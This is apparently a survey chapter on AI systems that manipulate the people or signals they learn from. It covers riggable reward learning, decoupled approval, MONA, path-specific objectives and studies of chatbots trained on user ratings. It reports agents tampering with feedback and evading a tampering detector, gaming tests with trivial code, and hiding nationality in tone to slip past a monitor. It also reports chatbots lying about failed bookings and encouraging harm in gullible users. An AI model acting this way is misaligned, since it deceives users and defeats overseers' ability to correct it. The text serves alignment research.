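A recommender with a fixed model of its user's original opinions learns nothing more about her. Many designs instead let the agent keep learning what its principal wants while it acts, so it may influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traces the problem to a conflict between an agent's current values and those it is about to learn, which gives it a motive to manipulate the learning. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that would prevent this to different degrees.

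Let $h$ be a complete history of what the agent does and observes. A learning process $\rho$ assigns each history a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ that $R$ is the correct reward function. The environment $\mu$ determines how the world will respond to the agent, including how people would answer its questions. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and starts with a prior $\xi$ over the possibilities. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ links environments to reward functions so that, for every history,

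$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

The environment determines which reward function is correct, and the agent's experience only provides evidence about which environment it is in. Being unriggable is a weaker property, which requires that the reward function the agent expects to learn, on average, is the same whatever policy it follows.

In the running example, a child who must choose between banking and medicine asks one parent and adopts the answer. A child who adopts the banker's reward function can expect a reward of 10, and one who adopts the doctor's can expect only 1.

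If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child picks a career by picking a parent. Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is then one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking and a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, and no rule can make both careers the correct one in the same environment.

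Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 minus 1 while asking the father yields only 1, even though asking the father scores higher under both functions.

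Unriggable learning can fail in a stranger way. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if the other colour wins. The chance that its reward will depend on white winning is one half either way, so the learning is unriggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing at chess deliberately is much easier than winning.

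Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if we instead tell it to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, because what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. More generally, we can make any learning process uninfluenceable by choosing a default policy and treating as correct whatever the agent would have learned by following it.

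They compared the two learners in a small simulated grid, with money above the starting square, a stethoscope below it and a parent on either side. The default policy was to walk straight to the mother. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided them and took the money, because it counted banking as half right until it asked. It expected a reward of 4.9 but got -0.1 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual learner went straight to the stethoscope and got 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but got 2.45 by the mother's standard, while the counterfactual learner walked to the mother and got 5.0.

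The method has two limitations. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must specify a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". A principal who expects to correct her agent as she goes along may find that too restrictive. Uninfluenceability also protects only the standard that the agent learns. A recommender with no influence over that standard may still change its user a great deal as a side effect.

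### Choosing the baseline

All the rewards in that experiment depend on the decision to treat the mother's answer as correct. If the default policy had been to walk to the father, the learner who asked the nearer parent would have made no mistake. The mathematics works equally well with either parent, so the experimenters had to choose one, and their choice determines the child's career when the parents disagree.

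A recommender's designers face the same choice when they ask what a reader would have thought without its influence. They could compare her opinions with those she would have formed if she had seen no posts, a list of the newest posts, last year's version of the system or a rival site. Suppose that without the site she would have spent her evenings watching a partisan television channel. Her "uninfluenced" opinions would then be the ones the channel would have given her. A designer who finds this unacceptable might instead imagine her reading a balanced newspaper, but that means deciding which influences on her are legitimate, which the principal's endorsement was supposed to determine.

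Designers must also decide how much of the agent's influence to remove. If they switch the recommender off for one reader, her friends still use it and repeat what it showed them. Imagining that the company never launched it removes that influence too, but requires predicting how a whole society would have been different. This choice hardly matters for a small change to one person's feed, but it could completely change the answer for a system that millions of people use every day.

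Perhaps the reader should choose the baseline herself, since this respects her authority over her own opinions and she may have good reasons to prefer one comparison to another. But the agent can influence that choice too, so she would have to make it before the agent has much power over her, when she knows least about how the system works. The choice of baseline is therefore normative, and whoever makes it needs a reason from outside the causal model.

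### What stays the same

Even with an agreed baseline, it is unclear which other facts to keep when we imagine away an influence. Armstrong's follow-up post, *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* (2021), illustrates this with a murder trial. A journalist lets slip that the accused took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he hadn't. Armstrong distinguishes four ways for a juror to obey:

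- **Causal.** The juror sets "took part in the brawl" to false and cuts it off from its causes, but keeps everything seen in court. Now the remarks of the journalist and the judge need another explanation, perhaps a conspiracy, and a conspiracy suggests that the accused is innocent.
- **Evidential.** The juror treats the falsehood as ordinary evidence and cuts nothing. If the accused has a gang tattoo, and every member of the gang was at the brawl, the juror may have to suppose that a mad tattooist marked him in his sleep.
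- **Closest world.** The juror also changes a few observations, and imagines a trial with no tattoo and no outburst.
- **Closest model.** A juror who is an old friend of the accused and saw him plan the brawl would have to deny too much. This juror reasons instead as someone who knew nothing special about the accused.

The judge doesn't want an acquittal based on an imaginary conspiracy. The juror can work this out only by knowing that the instruction is meant to make the trial fair. Armstrong concludes that the purpose of a counterfactual determines which kind to use.

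The gardener's case has the same structure. She owns a spade, rents an allotment and has friends who grow leeks. If we keep all of these but set her interest to what it would have been without the site, she has no apparent reason to rent the allotment, and a predictive model may infer that someone else talked her into it. If we remove them too, the result is more coherent, but we have removed a year of friendships as well as the steering. The second version seems better for judging whether the site was entitled to steer her, since she made those friends because of the steering. But it would be odd to pretend that she has no allotment when deciding what the site should show her tomorrow.

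Armstrong and Gorman mention a counterfactual that avoids some of these problems, in which the agent acts as though a random future event will turn out in one stated way. Nothing the agent can do or observe now is evidence about that event, so no other variable can serve as a proxy for it. They are less sure about the envelope example, where the agent imagines having followed a different policy, because that counterfactual may not be independent of everything else the agent considers. A random event is better in this respect, but designers would have to find one that bears on what the principal thinks.

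### What experiments can't reveal

A randomized trial can measure a recommender's average effect, but the endorsement test depends on what a particular user would have said without the recommender, and nobody can observe the same user both with and without it. Suppose a site gives the recommender to a random half of its new users and a list of the newest posts to the rest. A year later, half the people in each group say they would welcome more posts about gardening. The result would be the same whether the recommender had changed nobody's mind or had changed everybody's, leading all those who would have said no to say yes and all those who would have said yes to say no.

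Averages are enough for some purposes, such as detecting that a feed makes its readers angrier overall, but not when a system must count an action's effects along some causal paths and ignore those along others. *Path-Specific Objectives* cites a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl on when experiments can identify effects along particular paths, and notes that experiments generally can't identify them beyond a single time step.

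The obstacle is a variable that affects the outcome through both a path that counts and one that doesn't. Suppose that what a player learns in a match affects spending both directly and through how the player ranks the weapons. To leave out only the effect through rankings, the software must estimate what a player would buy if the spending decision reflected having learned to fight with a mace but the rankings did not. An experimenter can give one player an opponent with a mace and another an opponent with a sword, but can't give the same player both histories at once.

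Designers then have to calculate the answer from a causal model whose assumptions they cannot fully check against the data. This may be tolerable for a weapon in a game, where a wrong answer costs someone \$15. It is less tolerable for a person's politics, because two models that fit the same records could give different answers about what she would have thought, and the designers could not find out which was right.

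### Uninfluenced and uninformed

Even if we knew exactly what the principal would have said without the agent's influence, her answer might be a poor guide, because it would leave out whatever she learned from the agent. Suppose a medical assistant warns a patient that her sleeping pills are dangerous to take with her new heart medicine. Without the assistant, she would have wanted to keep taking both. Under a strict counterfactual test, that wish is the standard, so the warning counts as a departure from what she wants.

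A designer could ask instead what the principal would have said if the agent had not influenced her and she had known the relevant facts. This test works well in the case of the pills, since nearly everyone agrees that the danger is relevant. But for the reader of a political feed, which facts are relevant is itself a political question. Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent had a similar problem with the condition "if she had been rational".

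Taking away one agent's influence also leaves every earlier influence in place. Someone who comes to a new site after five years on a manipulative one brings the opinions she formed there. The new recommender can fully satisfy the original-opinions design by serving those opinions, as the initial-reward rule did when Bob was already a conspiracy theorist. Its designers could instead use the opinions she held before she joined the old site, but she was nineteen then and had opinions from her parents and her school, and it isn't obvious that those should determine what she reads at twenty-four.

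## Approval of one action at a time

It is hard to work out what someone would think today if the past year had gone differently. It is easier to ask whether they approve of the agent's next action, before it has affected anyone. The agent can then use that approval to make one decision at a time.

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed" agent. For each action open to it, the agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate that action if she considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer may be the principal herself or someone who acts for her. The agent only has to predict her ratings, while she has to think about where each action will lead when she decides how to rate it.

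A chess program whose goal is to win will play any winning move it finds, including moves its owner can't understand. An approval-directed program plays the moves its owner thinks are good, so it is limited by her judgement and by its ability to predict that judgement. Christiano hoped to reduce these limits by improving overseers and agents together. He also expected mistakes to do less damage with approval-directed agents. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially one day, the agent's work will be poor, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal gains by hiding the error from people who would correct it.

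The overseer's rating scale matters because the agent is often unsure how she will rate an action. Suppose it thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that she knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. If she would instead rate driving onto a collapsing bridge at minus 1,000, the expected rating falls to about minus 9, so the agent takes the long way round.

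Approving an action differs from endorsing its results. When the recommender's site asked the gardener what she thought after a year, the posts had already changed her. An overseer who rates the next post judges it before it has had any effect. But the overseer might approve three hundred gardening posts, each on its merits, without ever judging how together they steer the gardener over a year. And if the agent writes the descriptions the overseer relies on, it may gain more by describing an action persuasively than by finding a better one.

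### Rating one action and taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) look for a way to train agents that doesn't reward "tampering", their term for interfering with feedback. They imagine a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. It might learn to make her easier to satisfy, or simply more inclined to give high ratings.

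Their method is decoupled approval. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, which they call the query. It learns only from that rating.

Suppose an agent can either do its work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which she rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, it receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. Now suppose the agent chooses independently which action to take and which to ask about, at first picking each option half the time. The button then adds 10 to half of all ratings, whichever action they are for. The agent receives an average of 6 for working and 5 for pressing the button, so it learns to work.

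The proof generalises this example. Let $k$ be the query, $\delta(s,k)$ the supervisor's true rating of it in state $s$, and $c_{s'}$ the amount that the resulting state $s'$ adds to the rating. The method makes each query more or less likely in proportion to the rating the agent sees. With $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\theta$ for its adjustable parameters, the average adjustment is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

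The tampering term splits off because $s'$ depends on the action taken, and the agent drew $k$ separately. Its last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the queries always add up to one. This leaves the adjustment the agent would have made from honest ratings.

Decoupling therefore removes the agent's incentive to inflate the ratings in general, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid actions that inflate them, and it doesn't correct a supervisor who approves of the wrong things. Uesato and colleagues assume that her ratings are accurate and already account for long-term consequences. They also point out that she may find it harder to rate an action the agent didn't take, because she never sees what it would have led to.

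The proof also assumes that tampering raises all ratings in a state by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues admit that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise only their own ratings. If the button adds 10 only when the query is about pressing the button, the agent sees an average rating of 1 for working and 5 for pressing, so decoupling no longer protects it.

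Persuasion is usually self-aggrandizing in this sense. A campaign for celebrity trials makes a reader approve of posts about trials but may not improve her opinion of posts about gardening. Decoupled approval therefore protects the record of someone's judgement better than it protects the judgement itself. The researchers suspect that it may still help if the agent seldom selects self-aggrandizing actions, but they leave a rigorous answer to later work.

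They tested the method in a 3D simulation where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a door the agent can unlock is worth 10. The distance between two blocks on the floor records the feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by moving a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

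| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, by Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, by Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, by policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, by policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward delivered directly, without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

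Policy gradients adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as in the formula above. The agent in the last row has nothing to gain from the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. Decoupling lowered the rate to that level with policy gradients and most of the way to it with Q-learning.

Approval without decoupling already brought much of the improvement. An agent that learned from approval considered only the rating of its present action, so it had no reason to go looking for the blocks. It collected apples and moved a block only when it came across one. The penalty for tampering helped much less. Its detector had caught all tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that did train against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

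The approval in these experiments came from a neural network trained on the task with the true rewards, rather than from a person. The approval was therefore accurate, and the agent could not manipulate it.

### Looking one step ahead with someone else's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop the one-step part of this idea. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses an action for the sum of its present and future rewards. In state $s$, a MONA agent instead chooses the action $a$ that maximises

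$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, so the agent gains nothing now by preparing a trick that pays off later. The redesigned recommender from *Agent Incentives* is a special case, as the researchers note, in which the environment supplies no reward and the agent relies entirely on the other term.

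The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. The simplest of the three test environments is a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The designers want one block in the hole, and the camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. An agent can push one block in front of the camera and then earn reward for putting both in the hole. The agent learned to block the camera when trained with a long horizon, but not when trained with MONA.

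In the other two environments, the agents were language models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each task had two steps. In a programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward and did better on the good tests. The researchers ran each method ten times and gave both the same ratings. The methods differed only in whether training also credited the tests for the reward the program later earned.

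In the third environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality matched it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model stopped triggering the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio as very low, but stressed how little disposable income an English teacher with identical finances had. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

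One experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers had reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so they were rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, yet it still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training.

Almost by definition, MONA earns less measured reward than a method that optimises all future rewards. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thinks a move is a blunder won't approve it, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. The agent can still do better than its teachers. The researchers prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does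 at least as well as one that copies the expert perfectly. They had much more capable systems in mind than those of 2025, and advised against using MONA for the 2025 systems because people could generally detect and correct their reward hacks.

The overseer must also base approval on a forecast rather than on observed outcomes. To test this, the researchers passed each loan summary to a fixed copy of a model and rated the summary by scoring the copy's decision. The agent soon learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries again, because the fixed model responded to it. Something similar could happen if the overseer consulted a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

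Farquhar and colleagues applied the graphical criterion for instrumental control incentives to their own design. A MONA agent has no such incentive over later states and rewards, but it does have one over the approval of its current action. It can still gain by making a human rater think that the action will turn out well. The problem that started the endorsement regress therefore remains, but only within a single step. How much protection this gives depends on the size of the step, since an agent has far more room to influence its overseer in a forty-page report than in one chess move. The researchers advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and they warn that this could be a severe limit for a very capable system.

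### Three effects of a shorter horizon

A planning horizon is the number of steps over which a system adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues found that other researchers disagreed about how the horizon affects a system's influence on people. Some recommended short horizons to prevent influence, some gave examples of influence at a horizon of one step, and one suggested that longer horizons could remove certain kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

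A short horizon prevents some kinds of influence. If it takes ten conversations to talk someone into a belief, a system that optimises one conversation at a time can't carry out the whole plan within its horizon. In this respect a shorter horizon is always preferable, because a system with a longer one can still do everything that takes less time.

It can also remove the incentive to influence people. In the earlier example, converting Bob to conspiracy theories takes one step but is worthwhile only from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple models in which a person can change once and never change back. If the change leads to a higher average reward per step in the long run, a system that optimises real-time reward will bring it about once its horizon is long enough, however much reward is lost at first. For example, if a change loses 1,000 points at once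 and gains one point at every later step, the loss is made up for after a thousand steps.

The remaining effect works the other way, because a system with a short horizon can miss later losses from its influence. Suppose a clickbait headline gets three clicks from a trusting reader and an ordinary one gets two. Clickbait destroys her trust, and afterwards she gives clickbait one click and ordinary headlines none. A system that looks one step ahead compares three with two and shows the clickbait. It keeps showing her clickbait after she loses trust, since one click is better than none. A system that looks two steps ahead compares 3 + 1 clicks for showing clickbait twice with 2 + 3 for showing an ordinary headline and then clickbait. It shows the ordinary headline, and if it plans afresh at each step, it keeps showing ordinary headlines. Carroll and colleagues point out that avoiding clickbait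 was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Short horizons prevent slow influence, but they can encourage influence that is rewarded immediately. Lengthening the horizon doesn't always help a system achieve its objective either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets minus 91.

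MONA's approval term is meant to account for effects that fall outside the agent's short horizon. An overseer who knows that clickbait destroys trust can mark it down before the reader sees it, and an agent that looks only one step ahead will then avoid it. But if nobody has yet noticed that a new kind of headline puts readers off, the overseer can't mark it down for that reason, and the agent can't learn this from the later drop in clicks.

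### Whether an agent looks one step ahead

It isn't always clear whether an agent looks only one step ahead. Carey's thesis discusses a Q-learner, an example suggested by Christiano. The Q-learner can have an instrumental control incentive over the future state if the modeller treats the whole program as the agent, but not if the agent is only the part that picks the highest prediction. Carey notes that modelling the predictor as a second agent, with the goal of accurate predictions, doesn't bring the incentive back.

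Like the Q-learner, a MONA agent takes the action that currently has the highest score, so a diagram that starts from the score looks the same for both. But the Q-learner's scores come from the rewards that followed earlier decisions, so blocking a camera gets a high score if it led to more reward. The MONA agent's scores come from an overseer's forecast, and she will score blocking the camera highly only if she thinks it is a good idea.

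Farquhar and colleagues recognise that MONA would be equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning if an overseer let each course of action play out, observed the final reward and calculated her approval from it as ordinary training does. As evidence that the method can perform well, they also prove that with ideal approval, equal to the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, a MONA agent finds a policy that is optimal by the original rewards. But if blocking the camera is optimal by those rewards, an overseer giving ideal approval would approve of it. The method is safe because the overseer approves of something other than the measured reward, so anyone who wants to rely on a short horizon needs to know first where the ratings come from.

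### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Overseers with foresight are expensive, while companies can collect ratings from their own users for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on such ratings in conversations of only one or two steps. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by other language models. The researchers collected the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and trained the chatbot to produce more of what the users had liked and less of what they had disliked.

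The experiment used four kinds of conversation. In the first version, all the users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval.

- **Therapy.** Users said they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, violence or theft, and gave high ratings to a chatbot that supported them. It learned to encourage them and to leave out the risks.
- **Booking.** Users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Admitting the error brought bad ratings. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.
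- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the chatbot well if they tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to omit the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions in their questions, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

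Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Background information implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Other differences in the users' backgrounds were enough to produce this result without describing the gameable users as gullible.

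This is a serious problem for approval as a test, because nearly all of this chatbot's users would have good reason to approve of it, and so would an inspector who read a random sample of its conversations. Standard tests didn't help much either, because training on gameable ratings often left a model's scores for flattery and toxic language unchanged. With 2% of users gameable, the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model.

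Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy worked.

The other remedy was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and veto harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried giving this judge a plain instruction, a written list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried a version that used vetoed answers as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every case. In the booking conversations, vetoes stopped the chatbot from lying about its success,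 but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge was less likely to detect. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed much of the worst material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

This judge is something like MONA's overseer, in that the chatbot is flattering the user, not the judge. But the judge only removed examples, and the users' ratings still determined what the chatbot learned from the rest. MONA would not fix the flattery, because a flattering answer is a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent this kind of sycophancy.

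They also suggest that an agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, though they warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely. An experiment by Williams and colleagues gives some support to this warning. When they let one of the chatbots write down its reasoning before answering, which it had not been trained to do, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent, but it is better evidence that the explanations an overseer reads could be persuasive and wrong.

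The study shows what training can produce if some users give ratings of this kind, but not how many real users do. The researchers call the set-up of the advice conversations unrealistic. The study does show that a horizon of one or two steps gives no protection when the person who rates an answer is also the person it is meant to please. It does not show whether longer horizons make things worse. In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than in the short conversations.

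Having someone other than the user judge the model's answers would help. Williams and colleagues observe that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't tailor them to one person's weaknesses. However, the annotator's approval is not the user's. She can say that a reply looks helpful, but she can't consent on the user's behalf to having his opinions changed, and she doesn't know whether he would endorse the change.

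## Removing the incentive instead of asking for endorsement

Every version of the test so far needs a verdict on what the agent does, whether from the user, an overseer or a hypothetical user whom nobody influenced. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt propose a way to do without one. They train a recommender so that it gains nothing by changing its users' preferences, which avoids what they call the "unenviable task" of writing down which preferences those users should have.

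The redesigned recommender that counts the original user's clicks removes the incentive for a single decision. The 2022 paper extends the idea to long sequences of decisions and to anything designers would rather the agent not use as a means to its goal.

### Delicate state

The method divides the state of the world into a robust part, $S$, and a delicate part, $Z$. Something is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning designers would find it hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are a plausible example. The cost of video bandwidth is not, because a company may know exactly how it wants to price bandwidth.

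Farquhar, Carey and Everitt list five reasons why something may be subtle:

- Its possible values may have no ethical ranking, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine. Political views are again the obvious case.
- A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it.
- The designers may know the right reward and be unable to enforce it. If an agent rewrites its own reward function, the new function may no longer punish it for having done so.
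- The law may forbid the reward. A trading program that deliberately moves the price of an asset may be manipulating the market.
- The designers may leave something out of the objective because of the agent's role, much as a judge applies the law as it stands and ignores the political consequences.

Someone might prefer this approach to the endorsement test even when endorsement is easy to get. The trading program's client, for example, may be delighted with a price that the program pushed up, but that doesn't make the manipulation acceptable.

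The click-counting recommender shows that designers can't deal with delicate state just by leaving it out of the reward. A kinder objective may not help either. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent whose goal is the welfare of a whole population, a few of whom can override it. This goal gives the agent no reason to destroy the population, but the agent can still gain by making an override less likely. If the goal counts everyone's welfare equally, the harm of capturing five overseers in a population of ten million falls on only one person in two million. Clark restricts the argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in being corrected, and accepts that how common such agents are is disputed. Within those limits, the argument is a reason to work on the incentive as well as the goal.

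### Building the objective

The method is based on path-specific effects, which measure only some of the ways one thing affects another. Researchers have used them in medicine and in work on discrimination. Carey relays the example of admissions to Berkeley, which rejected women more often than men because women more often applied to departments that admitted few people. Silvia Chiappa argued that the college was not being unfair, since applicants chose their departments freely. A measure of unfairness would therefore count only the effect of applicants' gender that does not pass through their choice of department.

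A path-specific objective treats an agent's action in the same way. It counts the effect of the action on utility, except for whatever passes through the delicate state. For each decision, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The designers choose a default action, $\bar a$.
2. They work out how the delicate state would develop if the agent took it. Call the result $Z_{\bar a}$.
3. For each action $a$ that the agent might take, they simulate what would follow in the rest of the world, but put in $Z_{\bar a}$ wherever the delicate state would affect anything.
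4. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility in this mixed simulation.

The quantity it maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards. Strictly speaking, the path-specific effect is this quantity minus the expected utility of the default action. The subtraction is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which one comes out best.

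The formula for the instrumental control incentive uses a very similar substitution, but only to test whether an incentive is present. Here the substitution is part of the objective, so the agent is optimal for an altered diagram that has no arrows into $Z$ from the agent's actions or from the robust state, now or at any later step. That diagram has no path from the decision to $Z$, so by the criterion in *Agent Incentives* there can be no instrumental control incentive over $Z$ in it.

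The designers must also remove the arrows from the robust state, because the agent could otherwise exert its influence indirectly through that state. For example, a recommender might get a user to spend longer on the site, where everything else she reads changes her opinions. For the same reason, the value the designers put in must not depend on anything the agent's present action affects.

Posts still influence their readers outside the simulation. A path-specific objective removes the agent's incentive to influence the chosen variables, but the agent can still plan far ahead about the others. By contrast, Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to remove the incentive to influence anything that happens after the present step.

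### Estimating what would have happened

The second step is the difficult one, and the paper offers three ways to carry it out. The most principled is a policy baseline, in which the designers pick a policy they trust and simulate how the delicate state would develop under it. This requires a good simulation of the whole system. If they lack one but know roughly how the delicate state tends to change by itself, they can use a state baseline, which predicts its next value from the present state of the world. The crudest option is to record the delicate state and hold it fixed, which works if they can measure it and expect it to change little.

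Several designs from earlier sections are special cases of this approach. Current-reward-function optimisation and the recommender with a model of the original user both hold something fixed, and decoupled approval resembles a policy baseline that draws a second action from the agent's own policy. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt argue that all of these designs therefore assume, though their inventors had not acknowledged it, that the delicate state is not harmed when the agent affects it without an incentive to.

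### The person on the path

A toy problem shows what the objective does. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way always gets the agent there, but the ice cream has melted by then, so the reward is 1. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push this person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the path.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, earning 10 in total. Suppose the designers mark the person's position as delicate and hold it fixed at its present value in the simulation. The person is then still on the path after the agent barges, so the short way earns 0. The agent takes the long way, which earns 1.

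If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the present value is "river", so the short way earns 10 in the simulation too and the agent takes it. To show this, the researchers also tested an agent that took a random action 10% of the time and so occasionally barged by accident. They scored every agent a second time with a penalty of 11 for barging, to represent what the designers really care about.

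| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random mistakes | Usually takes the long way, but takes the short way after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The low reward in the second row is intended, since the reward function left out something that mattered. In this problem the designers could have added a penalty for pushing people into rivers, because everybody knows that is bad. The method is for cases in which they couldn't write the penalty down.

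The agent in the last row takes its ice cream and leaves the person in the water, because it has no motive to help, just as it had no motive to push. The outcome is worse if the long way is so narrow that the agent knocks a second walker into the river whenever it passes. The agent gains nothing from her fall, so a path-specific objective that treats her position as delicate still scores the long way at 1, and the agent goes that way every time.

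### A population of recommenders

The paper's other experiment borrows a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). They studied systems that improve their measured performance by changing the people or conditions on which they are measured. Such an incentive can exist without training ever leading a system to act on it, and they looked for the conditions under which it does.

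One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next round. An agent trained only on its present reward should defect, and with the basic training method it almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst agents in a group with copies of the best. Large populations often began to cooperate, although each agent still learned only from its present reward, because selection favoured agents whose earlier cooperation had raised their current reward. A short horizon is therefore harder to guarantee than it looks, since selection between agents may favour behaviour that raises later rewards even when each agent is trained only on its present reward.

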